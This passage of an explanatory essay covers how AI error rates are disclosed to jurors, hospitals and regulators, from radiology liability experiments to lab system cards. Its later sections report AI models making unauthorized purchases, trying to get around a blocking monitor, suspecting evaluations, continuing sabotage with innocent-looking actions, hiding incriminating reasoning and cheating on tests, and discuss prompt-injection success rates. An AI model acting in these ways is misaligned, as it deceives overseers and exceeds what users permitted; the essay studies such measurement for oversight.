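| AI found it, and has a false discovery rate of 50% | 48.8% | 73.1% |
| AI missed it too | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI missed it too, and has a false omission rate of 1% | 34.0% | 56.4% |

In the bleed case, the share of participants siding against the radiologist was about 17 percentage points higher when the radiologist contradicted a correct AI than when the radiologist used no AI. This difference disappeared when participants learned that half of the AI's flags are false. When the AI also missed the bleed, the share did not differ reliably from the no-AI share unless participants learned that only 1% of the AI's all-clears are wrong. It then fell to 34.0%, well below the no-AI share.

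The same disclosures lowered blame much less in the cancer case. Disclosing the false discovery rate lowered it by 5.6 points and disclosing the false omission rate by 7.1, and neither difference was statistically significant. The researchers suggest that participants may have seen the two illnesses and their outcomes as differing in severity. If the groups were of about equal size, the effect of disclosing the false discovery rate differed between the two stories (24 points against 6) by more than chance would usually produce. The difference for the false omission rate could easily be chance.

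Participants also answered alone, after reading a short description. Real jurors hear much more and then deliberate, which could make the effect larger or smaller. If a court drew twelve jurors at random from the participants who knew only that the AI had found the bleed, the chance that at least seven would start out against the radiologist would be about 92%, compared with about 36% if they had also been told the false discovery rate. So if majorities tend to win over minorities, disclosure could affect verdicts more than it affects individual opinions. But in a real trial the patient's lawyer would attack the figure, which nobody did in the experiment.

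### Two explanations for the effect

In *AI, Radiology Workflow, and Liability* (2026), an interview with the managed-care journal AJMC, Bernstein suggests that many people judge a radiologist harshly for contradicting AI because of their "magical thinking about AI." He thinks that telling them the AI's error rate reminds them that it makes mistakes, which makes them more forgiving of human mistakes too.

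This explanation fits the 50% false discovery rate well but the 1% false omission rate less well, because a juror who learns that 99% of all-clears are right mostly learns that the AI is very reliable.

Jurors may instead have drawn a separate conclusion from each figure. If half of all flags are false, radiologists have to overrule flags regularly, so overruling one seems more reasonable. If only 1% of all-clears are wrong, a bleed that the AI missed was presumably hard to see, and a careful radiologist might have missed it too. On this account, the first figure reduces blame by making the AI seem worse than jurors had thought, and the second by making it seem better.

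Another experiment could separate the two explanations by telling jurors that 20% of the AI's all-clears are wrong. A reminder that AI is fallible should still reduce blame, but a miss by both the AI and the radiologist would no longer suggest that the bleed was hard to see. The researchers tested only one value of each rate and chose values that help the radiologist, though both values are realistic for brain-bleed systems in an ordinary emergency department.

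No group learned the AI's sensitivity or specificity, or how often radiologists miss a bleed. The experiment compares disclosing one figure with disclosing none, so it can't show whether precision and the false omission rate affect blame more than other statistics would.

### Whether the rates say anything about care

In a later experiment by the same team, participants were instructed that the law requires radiologists to use the care, skill and knowledge "ordinarily used by radiologists" in the circumstances. AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026) reproduces the short instruction. An AI's error rates describe the AI, so they can bear only indirectly on whether a radiologist met this standard.

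If an AI's false discovery rate is 50%, half of its flags are false and a perfect radiologist would overrule half of them, so this radiologist's disagreement with the AI is not in itself a sign of carelessness. But a flagged patient is also as likely as not to have a brain bleed. In the story used for the later experiment, the patient was about to receive t-PA, a drug that breaks up clots and can make a bleed worse. A 50% chance of a bleed is a strong reason to look at the scan again very carefully before overruling the flag, and it raises the standard by which that reading should be judged.

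Jurors judging how hard the bleed was to see need to know the share of bleeds that the AI misses. The false omission rate, which is the share of all-clears that are wrong, is useful to a doctor with an unexplained scan, but it is a poor guide for jurors, who already know that this patient had a bleed. The two figures can be very different because the false omission rate depends on the base rate. If an AI has a specificity of 95% and a false omission rate of 1%, it misses about 11% of bleeds when 8% of scans show one, and about 47% when 2% do. In the second case, jurors can infer little from the AI's miss about whether a radiologist should have found the bleed.

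The AI's finding on a particular scan can be evidence of whether the radiologist read it carefully. Suppose, for example, that one bleed in ten is faint and the rest are obvious. The AI misses half of the faint ones and 2% of the obvious ones. A careful radiologist, reading without the AI, misses 40% of the faint ones and 1% of the obvious ones, while a careless radiologist misses 60% and 20%. Also suppose that for each kind of bleed, the AI's misses are unrelated to the radiologist's.

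| What the AI did | Chance that the careful radiologist misses the bleed | Chance that the careless one does | How many times as likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown | 4.9% | 24% | 4.9 |
| Missed it | 30% | 49% | 1.7 |
| Found it | 3.1% | 22% | 7.2 |

When the AI misses a bleed, the chance that the bleed was faint rises from 10% to 74%, so a radiologist's miss is much weaker evidence of carelessness. When the AI finds the bleed, the radiologist's miss is stronger evidence. These numbers don't depend on how common bleeds are, so a juror could reason correctly without knowing the false discovery rate or the false omission rate. The juror would need to know how often the AI misses faint bleeds and how often it misses others.

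By this standard, the participants were right to blame the radiologist more when the AI had found the bleed. They gave the radiologist little credit when the AI had missed it, unless they also knew the false omission rate. Perhaps they took the 1% to mean that the AI rarely misses a bleed, but a system that misses nearly half of all bleeds can have the same false omission rate.

The law compares a radiologist with other radiologists, so their error rate may be the most relevant one. *Analysis of Perceptual Expertise in Radiology* cites older research in which radiologists made errors on 33% of films that contained an abnormality, judged against a panel of experts. In ordinary practice, where most studies are normal, the error rate is about 4%. A defence lawyer would prefer to cite the 33%, and a patient's lawyer the 4%. The 33% is closer to what jurors need because the image in the case did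 contain an abnormality, but a rate for brain bleeds on modern scans would be much better than either.

Such a figure might also counter hindsight bias, the tendency to think that an outcome was easier to foresee than it was. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* quotes Leonard Berlin, who studied malpractice suits against radiologists, on how hard it is to persuade jurors to excuse a trained radiologist for missing an abnormality once someone has pointed it out and they can see it for themselves. An AI's flag could make this even harder, because it points out the abnormality before the harm occurs.

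### The figure each side would choose

Lawyers have good reason to pick the error rate that helps their client. Suppose a hospital used an AI with a sensitivity of 89% and a specificity of 92%, and 8% of its head scans showed a bleed. In 10,000 scans, the AI would find 712 bleeds, miss 88, raise 736 false alarms and correctly clear the other 8,464. Each side could use these four counts to produce a true figure that helps its case.

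| | AI found the bleed and the radiologist overruled it | AI missed the bleed too |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologist's lawyer | 51% of its flags are false | Only 1% of its all-clears are wrong |
| Patient's lawyer | It wrongly flags only 8% of patients without a bleed | It misses 11% of bleeds |

The radiologist's lawyer would describe the AI as unreliable in the first case and reliable in the second, and the patient's lawyer would do the reverse. The jury experiment tested only the figures in the top row, so it shows what happens when the defence chooses the statistic and the patient's lawyer doesn't respond.

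An opposing lawyer could reply with the other figure, but the jurors would then have to reconcile 51% with 8%. The experiments on base-rate neglect show that most people find this difficult. A judge could reduce the problem by requiring both sides to use the same four counts and to say which patients each percentage describes.

A lawyer could also choose between the AI's average error rate and its confidence in the particular case. Suppose the AI's confidence figures were well calibrated and it had given this scan a 95% chance of showing a bleed. The radiologist's lawyer could still truthfully say that 51% of the AI's flags are false, but that average includes many flags with far lower confidence, so it would badly understate how serious this warning was. If the AI had given the scan only a 15% chance, the average would overstate the warning and be unfair to the radiologist.

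None of the experiments described here varied the AI's stated confidence, and all of them focused mainly on the clinician, so they can't show whether a confident mistake moves blame from the user to the company that built the AI. A company that publishes a high false discovery rate might seem to have given fair warning, but it would also give users a reason to ignore the AI's flags.

### Reading the scan twice

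Changing the radiologist's workflow can reduce blame about as much as disclosing a favourable error rate. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes an experiment that Bernstein's team published in *Nature Health* in March 2026, again using the brain-bleed case. All 282 participants read that the AI had correctly flagged the scan but the radiologist had seen no bleed. In one version, the radiologist read the scan only once, after seeing the flag. In the other, the radiologist read it both before and after seeing the flag, and missed the bleed both times.

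The preprint *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* reports that 106 of 142 people (75%) sided against the radiologist who read the scan once, while 74 of 140 (53%) sided against the one who read it twice. A difference this large would almost never arise by chance. Penn State describes the first group as "almost 50% more likely" to side with the patient, but the counts give 41%.

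The 53% is close to the 56.3% for a radiologist without AI in the earlier experiment, so reading twice seems to remove most of the penalty for contradicting a correct AI. Unlike the AI's false discovery rate, a second reading is direct evidence of the radiologist's care. Yet the two had similar effects, 22 points for the second reading and 24 for the false discovery rate. The comparison is across experiments, but it suggests that jurors may give a statistic about the AI as much weight as a fact about the radiologist's conduct.

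The experiment can't show which part of the double reading mattered. The preprint notes that participants may have cared more that the radiologist formed a view before seeing the AI's than that there were two readings. If so, a hospital could get the same legal protection by recording a first impression, which might take less time than a full second reading. AJMC adds that nobody knows whether a double reading would help a radiologist when the AI had missed the abnormality too. Bernstein says practices will have to weigh the lower legal risk against the extra reading time.

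Fear of blame may also change how radiologists read. Grayson Baird, who worked on both experiments, told Penn State that radiologists have an incentive not to disagree with AI, because a wrong disagreement "will be used against you". If they go along with the AI's false flags, patients undergo unnecessary scans and tests. Disclosing error rates to jurors would weaken but not remove this incentive. In the first bleed experiment, the radiologist who contradicted the AI did 23 points worse than the one who agreed with it when participants saw no error rates. The gap was 15 points when they saw the relevant rate in each case.

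### Lay and expert judges

Laypeople decide some malpractice cases, but in Germany judges usually rely on independent medical experts, whose opinion is often decisive. Two related studies compared how laypeople and doctors judge a physician who follows or rejects an AI's advice, but neither varied the AI's error rates.

For *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) recruited about 2,000 American adults in March 2020 and analysed the answers of 1,356. Participants read about a woman with ovarian cancer. An AI recommended either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug or one five times as high, and her doctor either accepted the recommendation or gave the other dose. The treatment harmed her in every version. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable physician could have made the same decision, so a higher rating means less blame.

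*How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024 with 1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians. The physicians imagined they were medical experts in the lawsuit.

| Doctor's decision | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German adults | German physicians |
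|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted advice to give the standard dose | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Rejected advice to give the standard dose | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |
| Accepted advice to give the higher dose | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Rejected advice to give the higher dose | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |

(The paper prints the physicians' rating for accepting the higher dose as 60.07, which is impossible on a seven-point scale. Its other statistics fit 6.07.)

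All four groups gave the lowest rating to the doctor who rejected advice to give the standard dose, and so went against both ordinary practice and the AI. When the AI recommended the higher dose, accepting or rejecting the advice made little difference to the doctor's rating. Following the AI therefore gave the doctor some protection, roughly enough to offset the departure from standard care.

Tacconelli and colleagues say they replicated the American result, and the overall pattern is the same. But the penalty for rejecting standard advice fell from 1.9 points in 2020 to 0.7 in 2023. Americans may have become less impressed by AI, or the difference may come from the methods. The later study worded its question differently and excluded nearly half of its American participants, while the earlier one excluded about a third.

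The German physicians were more lenient than either group of laypeople. Averaged over the four versions, their ratings were about two-thirds of a point higher than those of American adults in the same study. But they rated the doctor 0.7 points lower for rejecting standard advice from the AI, the same drop as among the American adults. Medical training therefore seems to make people more forgiving of a colleague in general, but not to reduce how much they mark one down for contradicting an AI.

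In both versions where the doctor rejected the advice, the harm made the AI look right in hindsight. When the doctor accepted the advice, it turned out badly, yet participants were fairly understanding. This fits Baird's worry that following an AI's advice is the safer choice for a doctor.

A panel of experts may not use an AI's error rates any better than a jury would. Most doctors in the Casscells experiment and its successors could not work out how often a positive result is right. If a lawyer gave them this figure, the precision, they would still have the harder task of deciding what it implies about a colleague's care. Tacconelli and colleagues also point out that the physicians in their study came from university hospitals and may have less courtroom experience than the experts whom German judges appoint.

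### Error rates in the rules of evidence

American courts already consider error rates before jurors hear scientific evidence. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the US Supreme Court listed a method's known or potential error rate among the factors federal judges can consider when deciding whether an expert's method is reliable enough. Other factors include whether anyone has tested the method and whether specialists generally accept it.

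The Daubert factor doesn't specify a denominator. The imaginary brain-bleed system above has an error rate of 51% among its flags, 1% among its all-clears, 11% among patients with a bleed and 8% among all scans. A judge who asks for "the" error rate could get any of these figures. Someone offering the AI's flag as evidence of a bleed should have to report how often its flags are wrong in a population similar to the patient's.

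Federal Rule of Evidence 702, which governs expert testimony, applies when an expert witness relies on an AI. The rule for AI output offered without an expert is less clear, and a committee of judges and lawyers has proposed a new Rule 707 to cover that case. *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) sets out the latest draft, which would ordinarily require an expert to explain how the AI reliably produced its output. In exceptional cases, a judge could accept other proof.

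The notes to the draft say that such proof could include validation tests and studies "indicating a low rate of error". They use nearly the same phrase about systems whose reasoning nobody can explain, and they don't specify which error rate in either place. They also tell judges to ask whether anyone has validated the AI in circumstances similar enough to the case, which would help if judges counted the base rate as one of those circumstances. Otherwise a company could satisfy the phrase with a 1% false omission rate even though half of its system's flags are false.

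The draft notes also suggest that judges consider warning jurors that machine-generated evidence can be wrong. If Bernstein is right that a reminder of AI's fallibility makes people more forgiving, this warning could help a radiologist who had overruled an AI, even if it didn't include an error rate. But his experiments didn't test such a warning.

Rule 707 might not cover the flag in a case like the brain bleed. *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*, an analysis by the law firm Proskauer, reports that the committee's own example was an AI diagnostic report concluding that a physician missed a diagnosis. That would be close to an expert opinion. But a patient's lawyer could argue that a flag the radiologist saw at the time is only evidence of what the radiologist knew, and that jurors should hear about it whether or not the AI is reliable. The false discovery rate would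 then be most useful to the defence, as a reply to that evidence.

The rule is unlikely to settle these questions soon. In May 2026, the committee decided not to advance it and planned to have technology experts examine the new draft in the autumn. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that month that no version could take effect for more than three years. LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*, from a group that campaigns on civil court rules, describes an October symposium on whether the rule is needed. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that officials are "inching toward mothballing" the judiciary's work on AI rules. For now, the choice of error rate is largely up to the lawyers and their experts, unless a judge asks for the other rates.

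## What overseers need to see

Overseers have to decide about a system before anyone knows which cases it will get wrong. They set its threshold, compare it with rival products, look for groups of people it serves badly, and watch for decline once it is in use. They can do all of this with the four counts from the two-by-two table and the threshold that produced them, if they get a separate table for each important group and updated counts periodically. No single rate is enough. Overseers can also use the counts to calculate the base rate and to estimate how much of a difference between two figures could be due to chance.

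### Weighing missed cancers against needless reads

Net benefit combines a system's correct and false flags into one figure, using a trade-off that the overseer chooses:

net benefit = (true positives ÷ all cases) − (false positives ÷ all cases) × [t ÷ (1 − t)]

Here t is the risk above which the overseer would act on a case. The surgeons who accepted up to nine needless operations for each malignant tumour had a t of 10%. In the mammogram simulation, acting means having a radiologist read the exam. Suppose a hospital would accept up to 200 needless reads to find one cancer. Then t ÷ (1 − t) is 1/200, t is about 0.5%, and each needless read offsets 1/200 of the benefit of finding one cancer.

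With Mirai's threshold at 0.20, radiologists would read 641 exams with cancer and 28,368 without. The needless reads count as 142 cancers, which leaves 499. If radiologists read everything, they would read all 864 exams with cancer, but the 113,365 needless reads would count as 567, which leaves 297. Dividing each result by the total of 114,229 exams gives the net benefit per exam, which is higher with Mirai, so this hospital should let Mirai clear exams.

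Compared with reading everything, the policy saves 84,997 needless reads and gives up 223 cancers. It is therefore better if:

84,997 × [t ÷ (1 − t)] > 223, which simplifies to t > 223 ÷ 85,220 = 0.26%

The false omission rate, the share of cleared exams in which cancer is present, is 0.26%. Clearing exams is better than reading them all only if the hospital would accept a higher risk than that in a cleared exam. That means it must value finding one cancer at less than 381 needless reads.

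Bernstein and colleagues published counts for many thresholds in their full results, so we can use the same calculation to compare several policies. Each figure in the next table is the number of cancers among the exams read, minus the needless reads converted to an equivalent number of cancers.

| Exams that radiologists read | 100 needless reads accepted per cancer | 200 | 500 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
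| All | −270 | 297 | 637 | 751 |
| Scores above 0.05 | 92 | 454 | 670 | 743 |
| Scores above 0.20 | 357 | 499 | 584 | 613 |
| Scores above 0.30 | 373 | 461 | 514 | 531 |

The best policy differs from column to column. A vendor who recommends one threshold to every hospital is also choosing how many needless reads are acceptable to find one more cancer. That decision belongs to the hospital and arguably to its patients. The vendor could instead publish a table like this and let each hospital use the column that fits its own judgment.

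The 0.26% cancer rate among exams cleared at a threshold of 0.20 is the right figure for choosing between that threshold and reading every exam. To choose between 0.05 and 0.20, a hospital needs the rate among the 44,093 additional exams cleared at 0.20, which is 0.39%. A hospital that accepts a risk of up to 0.3% should stay at 0.05, even though the overall 0.26% is below its limit.

These calculations assume that radiologists catch every cancer in the exams they read, but they missed 148 of the 864 cancers. If the hospital leaves out the cancers in cleared exams that radiologists had also missed, the break-even risk falls to the net false omission rate of 0.17%, or about 600 needless reads per cancer. The assumption therefore makes the policy look worse than it is. This form of net benefit also treats every missed cancer as equally harmful and ignores the needless recalls that the policy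 would prevent.

### Comparing systems, groups and years

Two systems are hard to rank if one has the higher sensitivity and the other the higher specificity. Suppose a rival to Mirai flagged 780 of the 864 cancers and 45,000 of the exams without cancer. Its sensitivity would be 90%, compared with 74% for Mirai, and its specificity 60%, compared with 75%. It would find 139 more cancers but cause 16,632 more needless reads, or about 120 for each additional cancer. A hospital should prefer the rival if it accepts that many needless reads to find one more cancer, and otherwise keep Mirai. The comparison is only fair if both systems have scored the same exams.

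Most hospitals would have far fewer exams to test on. In a local test on 10,000 exams, Mirai would probably clear about 7,460, including about 20 with cancer. Chance alone could account for about 12 to 31, so the hospital could only narrow the false omission rate to between 0.16% and 0.41%. Its break-even point would be between about 240 and 610 needless reads per cancer. A vendor who reported "0.27%" without the counts would hide this uncertainty.

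The problem is worse for small groups of patients. If 5% of the women in the mammogram study belonged to a minority, they would have had about 43 of the cancers. Finding 32 of them would give a sensitivity of 74%, the same as for everyone else, but the true figure could be as low as 60% or as high as 85%. An overseer who sees equal percentages in two groups may conclude that the system serves both equally well, when there is too little evidence to tell. Groups with different base rates will also differ on some error statistics whatever the developer does, so an overseer needs each group's counts rather than one fairness score.

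Decline is hard to see for the same reason. The 864 cancers came from about 17 years of exams, or roughly 50 a year. If Mirai's sensitivity dropped from 74% to 64%, it would flag on average about 33 of a year's cancers instead of 38, a difference that could easily be due to chance. By the time the drop was clear, the system would have been missing extra cancers for years. The share of exams flagged is a much faster signal because it doesn't depend on follow-up. With about 560 exams a month, a jump from 25% to 30% would be unlikely to occur by chance. The hospital wouldn't know from the jump alone whether the patients, the scanners or the software had changed, but it would have a reason to look. It would still need to check outcomes, because some declines wouldn't change the share of exams flagged.

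### What the rules require

The European Union's AI Act imposes the broadest duties of this kind. They apply to "high-risk" systems, which include AI for hiring, credit assessment and policing, and AI in some regulated products. Article 15 requires these systems to maintain an appropriate level of accuracy throughout their life. Developers must declare that level and "the relevant accuracy metrics" in the instructions for use. Under Article 13, the instructions must also describe circumstances that could reduce accuracy and, where appropriate, how well the system performs for specific groups of people.

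These articles use "accuracy" to mean how well a system performs in general, and neither names a statistic. A developer could declare sensitivity and specificity and leave out precision, the base rate and the number of cases tested. A regulator could object that precision is "relevant" for a system that mostly looks for rare conditions, but the text doesn't settle the matter. Under Article 15, the European Commission must also encourage common benchmarks and ways of measuring accuracy, which may eventually narrow the choice of statistics.

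Neither article binds developers yet, because an amending law postponed them. The law took effect on 27 July 2026, days before most of the high-risk duties were due to start. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) describes it as the first substantive change to the Act. The industry association Leaseurope gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems embedded in products. Software that sorts mammograms would probably come under the later date, because it is a medical device.

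In the United States, the FDA published draft guidance on AI-enabled devices in January 2025. The 67-page draft covers a device's whole life and includes examples of the documents a company should submit (Al-Faruque, 2025, *FDA issues draft guidance on developing and managing AI-enabled devices*). In it, the FDA asks for results in relevant subgroups and offers a sample model card, a short summary of a system's purpose, data and performance. Because the guidance has to suit every kind of AI device, it leaves the choice of statistic largely to the developer. FDA guidance is also not binding, and this guidance is still a draft, though the agency has made finishing it a top priority for the fiscal year that began in October 2026 (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*). For devices that use generative AI, the FDA (2026) has published only a discussion paper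 seeking comments on how to evaluate them before sale and monitor them afterwards.

A third set of rules went further than the FDA draft and is about to end. Most American hospitals use health-record software certified by the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC). Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) explains that since January 2025, certified software with a predictive tool, such as a sepsis alert, has had to show users 31 facts about the tool. These include the population it is for, its known limits, how the developer validated it and how well it performs, measured by a statistic of the developer's choice.

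In October 2026 ONC finalized a rule that removes the 31 facts and a duty to manage the tools' risks. The agency had proposed eliminating 34 certification criteria (Covington, 2026), but *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that the final rule eliminates only 14 of the 60. Most of the changes take effect in the last days of December and the rest on 1 January 2027 (ONC, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*, 2026).

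Voluntary checklists are more specific than any of these rules. *PRIME 2.0* (Kagiyama, Tokodi et al., 2025) lists what researchers should report about AI for heart imaging. An international panel agreed on the items through repeated rounds of anonymous feedback and voting, and marked some as essential. Researchers should describe the patients' age, sex, race and other illnesses, and say who decided the right answers, what their qualifications were and, if possible, how often they disagreed. If a system might have learned something irrelevant, such as the make of the ultrasound machine, researchers should test it separately on images from each make.

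PRIME 2.0 recommends the term "reference standard" over "ground truth" because human labels can be wrong. If experts wrongly label 1% of healthy patients as sick, a perfect system would appear to miss those patients, who could outnumber the truly sick when a disease is rare. The checklist is for research papers, and the panel has left monitoring after release to a later publication. A purchaser who wants the same details from a vendor has to ask for them in the contract.

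### Error rates in system cards

AI laboratories release new models with system cards that describe how they tested the models for ability and safety. A card is often the most detailed account an outside overseer can get. Many of its figures are error rates, but their denominators are seldom the ones a purchaser needs.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports hallucination rates on ChatGPT conversations in which users of earlier models had reported a factual error. OpenAI counted how often Astra's answer contained any error and how often it repeated the reported one. It warns that these rates should be much higher than in ordinary use, because the conversations are unusually prone to errors. It gives a similar warning about its main safety tests, which it built from cases that existing models handled badly. The results can show progress, but a hospital or law firm can't use them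 to tell how many ordinary answers will be wrong.

Such test sets also favour the newer model. Suppose two models each get 10% of questions wrong, and their mistakes are unrelated. On a test of questions the first model always gets wrong, the first would score zero and the second 90%, although they are equally good. OpenAI acknowledges this for one set of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training), saying that earlier models' lower scores are expected because the prompts were written to defeat them. The same effect probably explains some of Astra's lead on the hallucination test, to the extent that the model it replaced makes the mistakes users had reported.

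For refusals, the card compares how safely Astra handles harmful requests with how helpfully it handles legitimate ones. These measures correspond to sensitivity and specificity, so a customer can't tell from them what share of refusals are mistakes. If one request in 1,000 is harmful, a model that refuses 99% of harmful requests and 0.5% of harmless ones would refuse 99 harmful and about 500 harmless requests out of every 100,000. More than 80% of its refusals would be mistakes. An overseer can't do this calculation without knowing what share of real requests are harmful.

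OpenAI ran the jailbreak tests without the classifiers it uses in production to catch harmful requests and answers. This is reasonable for measuring the model itself, but people use the model and the classifiers together. To judge the whole system, an overseer needs to know how often the classifiers stop attacks that get past the model, and how often they block legitimate users.

The test setup can also change how large an improvement looks. In simulated office work, Astra caused an unintended outcome, such as an unauthorized purchase, 3.4% of the time, compared with 18.8% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. When both models had instructions about when to ask the user for approval, the rates were 3.0% and 8.0%. OpenAI publishes both comparisons, but the second is the relevant one for users because they get those instructions by default. It shows an improvement of 5 percentage points instead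 of about 15.

Overseers also need to see how often prompt injections succeed when an attacker can retry. A prompt injection is an instruction hidden in a web page or email that is meant to take control of an agent. On OpenAI's own tests, Astra resisted 99.79% of attempts, up from 96.23% for Sol. At Astra's rate, at least one of 15 independent attempts would succeed about 3% of the time. The security company Gray Swan tested Astra with 1,810 selected attacks and estimated an 8.5% chance that at least one of 15 attempts would work, compared with 27.0% for Sol. The two results don't conflict, because the attacks were different, but an overseer who saw only the 99.79% would get a very different impression of Astra from one who saw only the 8.5%.

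In several of OpenAI's tests, Astra never misbehaved. For example, it never tried to get around a second model that had blocked its commands, whereas Sol tried to in 5% of runs. A result of zero failures is more reassuring when it comes from more runs. After 300 runs without a failure, the true rate could still be nearly 1%, which would mean almost 10,000 failures in a million uses. OpenAI cautions that seeing no failures in these tests does not show that Astra will respect every restriction elsewhere.

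Anthropic uses different measures. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, an unofficial digest of the 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview, lists separate tests for false statements of fact and for "input hallucinations", in which a model treats material it never received as if it had. Mythos Preview did better than earlier Claude models on nearly every honesty measure. These results help track Anthropic's progress, but a purchaser can't compare them with Astra's results on conversations that ChatGPT users had flagged. To compare the models, the purchaser would need to know how many questions on one shared test each model answered correctly, answered wrongly and declined.

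Outside testers also publish rates with narrow denominators. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave Mythos Preview a work history in which it had already reasoned about sabotage. AISI found that when the model continued the sabotage, its actions looked more innocent than its reasoning in 65% of cases, compared with 5–8% for two other Claude models. A reader who mistakes the 65% for a share of all runs could easily think that Mythos Preview deceives people most of the time.

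### Whether test results hold in use

Mirai gives an image the same score whether or not anyone is testing the system, so its results change only if the patients or scanners do. A language model can notice signs that it is being tested and behave differently. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that, in its tests, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation (a test of whether it behaves as its developers intend) in 96% of cases.

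The 96% is like a sensitivity, in that it measures how often the model suspects a test when there is one. An overseer also needs to know how often the model suspects a test during real work. If that figure were also 96%, the model would be just as suspicious in use, so the suspicion couldn't make its behaviour in tests unrepresentative. If it were 5%, the tests would mostly show how the model acts when it thinks someone may be checking.

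In its study of Mythos Preview, AISI found that every model it tested could reliably distinguish test scenarios from records of real use when asked to. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) examine separately whether models can do this when asked and whether they do it unprompted. They had four models work as research assistants in a simulated AI laboratory and looked for sabotage of safety research. A model that suspects a test may still behave the same way. To find out whether suspicion changes behaviour, researchers would have to vary how much the same task looks like a test and compare the results.

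The two main problems with test results bias them in opposite directions. Deliberately difficult cases make errors look more common than they are in ordinary use, while a model that behaves better when it suspects a test makes misbehaviour look rarer. Overseers can't assume that the two biases cancel out, so they also need rates from real use.

OpenAI came closer to real use by simulating Astra's work on more than 54,000 of its employees' coding tasks. Another model looked for misbehaviour, and on matched tasks Astra received about 53% fewer of the more serious flags than Sol. But the number of flags depends on how good the detector is as well as on how the model behaves. The two are related by a rearrangement of the rates in the two-by-two table:

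true rate of misbehaviour = (share flagged − false positive rate) ÷ (sensitivity − false positive rate)

Suppose a detector flags 1% of tasks and has a false positive rate of 0.5%. The true rate of misbehaviour is 0.6% if the detector's sensitivity is 80%, but 1.3% if its sensitivity is 40%.

This matters for Astra because the detector judged its written reasoning, and OpenAI found that Astra is less likely than Sol to write down anything incriminating. Some of the fall in flags could therefore come from the detector being less sensitive. But sensitivity would have had to fall by about half to explain all of it, and Astra also did better on tests that looked at its actions. So the improvement is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

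AISI was more open about its own detector in a study of models that cheat on tests. The researchers revised the detector several times to reduce false positives, and estimated how many cases it missed by running it on examples of cheating that people had found. They describe the resulting rates as lower bounds. The detector may miss more than they estimate, because cheating that people have already found is probably easier to detect than the rest.

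### Flattering figures and unread disclosures

One objection to such reporting is that developers will choose whatever makes them look good. They can pick a threshold with no false alerts, test on equal numbers of sick and healthy patients to raise precision, or leave out healthy patients whose scans are hard to read. Requiring the four counts and the threshold would expose the first two tricks, since anyone could see the missed cases and the artificial base rate, but not the third, because the counts don't show how easy the cases were. Detecting the third requires a description of the patients or a test on cases the developer didn't choose.

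Companies also choose how to score a test. On HealthBench, a test of answers to health questions, longer answers tend to score higher because they have more chances to include something the graders reward. OpenAI therefore deducts points for length. The older GPT-5.5 beats Astra by 58.4 to 56.9 without the deduction, but loses by 56.5 to 58.3 with it. The deduction is sensible, but a company could adopt a sensible rule because it likes the result. OpenAI prints both scores, so readers can judge for themselves. It also corrected Astra's HealthBench results 19 days after release because it had set up the test wrongly, so an overseer who had saved the first version would have had the wrong numbers.

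Independent testing is a stronger safeguard than fixed formats, but it usually depends on the developer's permission. AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before its release. About a week later, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, Anthropic left AISI out of pre-release testing for the first time. AISI has since tested Mythos 5.2 before release, but a regulator can't rely on access that a company is free to refuse. Apollo Research (2026), which tests models for signs of deception, argues that outside evaluators also need access to a model's internal workings, because a model that recognises a test could appear harmless. Apollo would benefit from such access, but its argument is sound.

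A long disclosure can be valuable to a hospital's purchasing committee even if it is useless at the bedside. The other common objection to such disclosures is that nobody reads them. According to the law firm Reed Smith, ONC cited a lack of demonstrated clinical utility when it proposed to drop its 31 facts. A doctor with a patient waiting may well not open a list of 31 items about a sepsis alert. But the list included facts that matter most when a hospital is choosing a product or deciding whether to keep it, such as how the developer validated the tool and who paid for it. ONC could have kept the list for purchasers and required a much shorter display for doctors.

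Even people who read the figures may not know what the percentages are a share of. The Next Web (2026) wrote simply that Astra's "hallucination rate" had fallen from 12.2% to 4.2%, although OpenAI's benchmark seems to cover only false claims about what the model can do. A purchaser who saw only the news report could reasonably expect 4.2% of all answers to contain a falsehood. A fixed format could help by including the denominator in the figure, for example "wrong on 42 of 1,000 questions about its own abilities".

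There is little direct evidence on how overseers read error rates. The experiments on base-rate neglect tested students, doctors and the public, and those on displays tested people deciding single cases. Regulators and purchasers have more time and can hire statisticians, so they may do better. But many hospital managers are doctors, and doctors did badly in the base-rate experiments. Researchers could ask purchasing committees to choose between the same two products, giving some committees percentages chosen by the vendors and others a standard table of counts. They could then compare how often the committees in each group chose the product that better suited their hospital.
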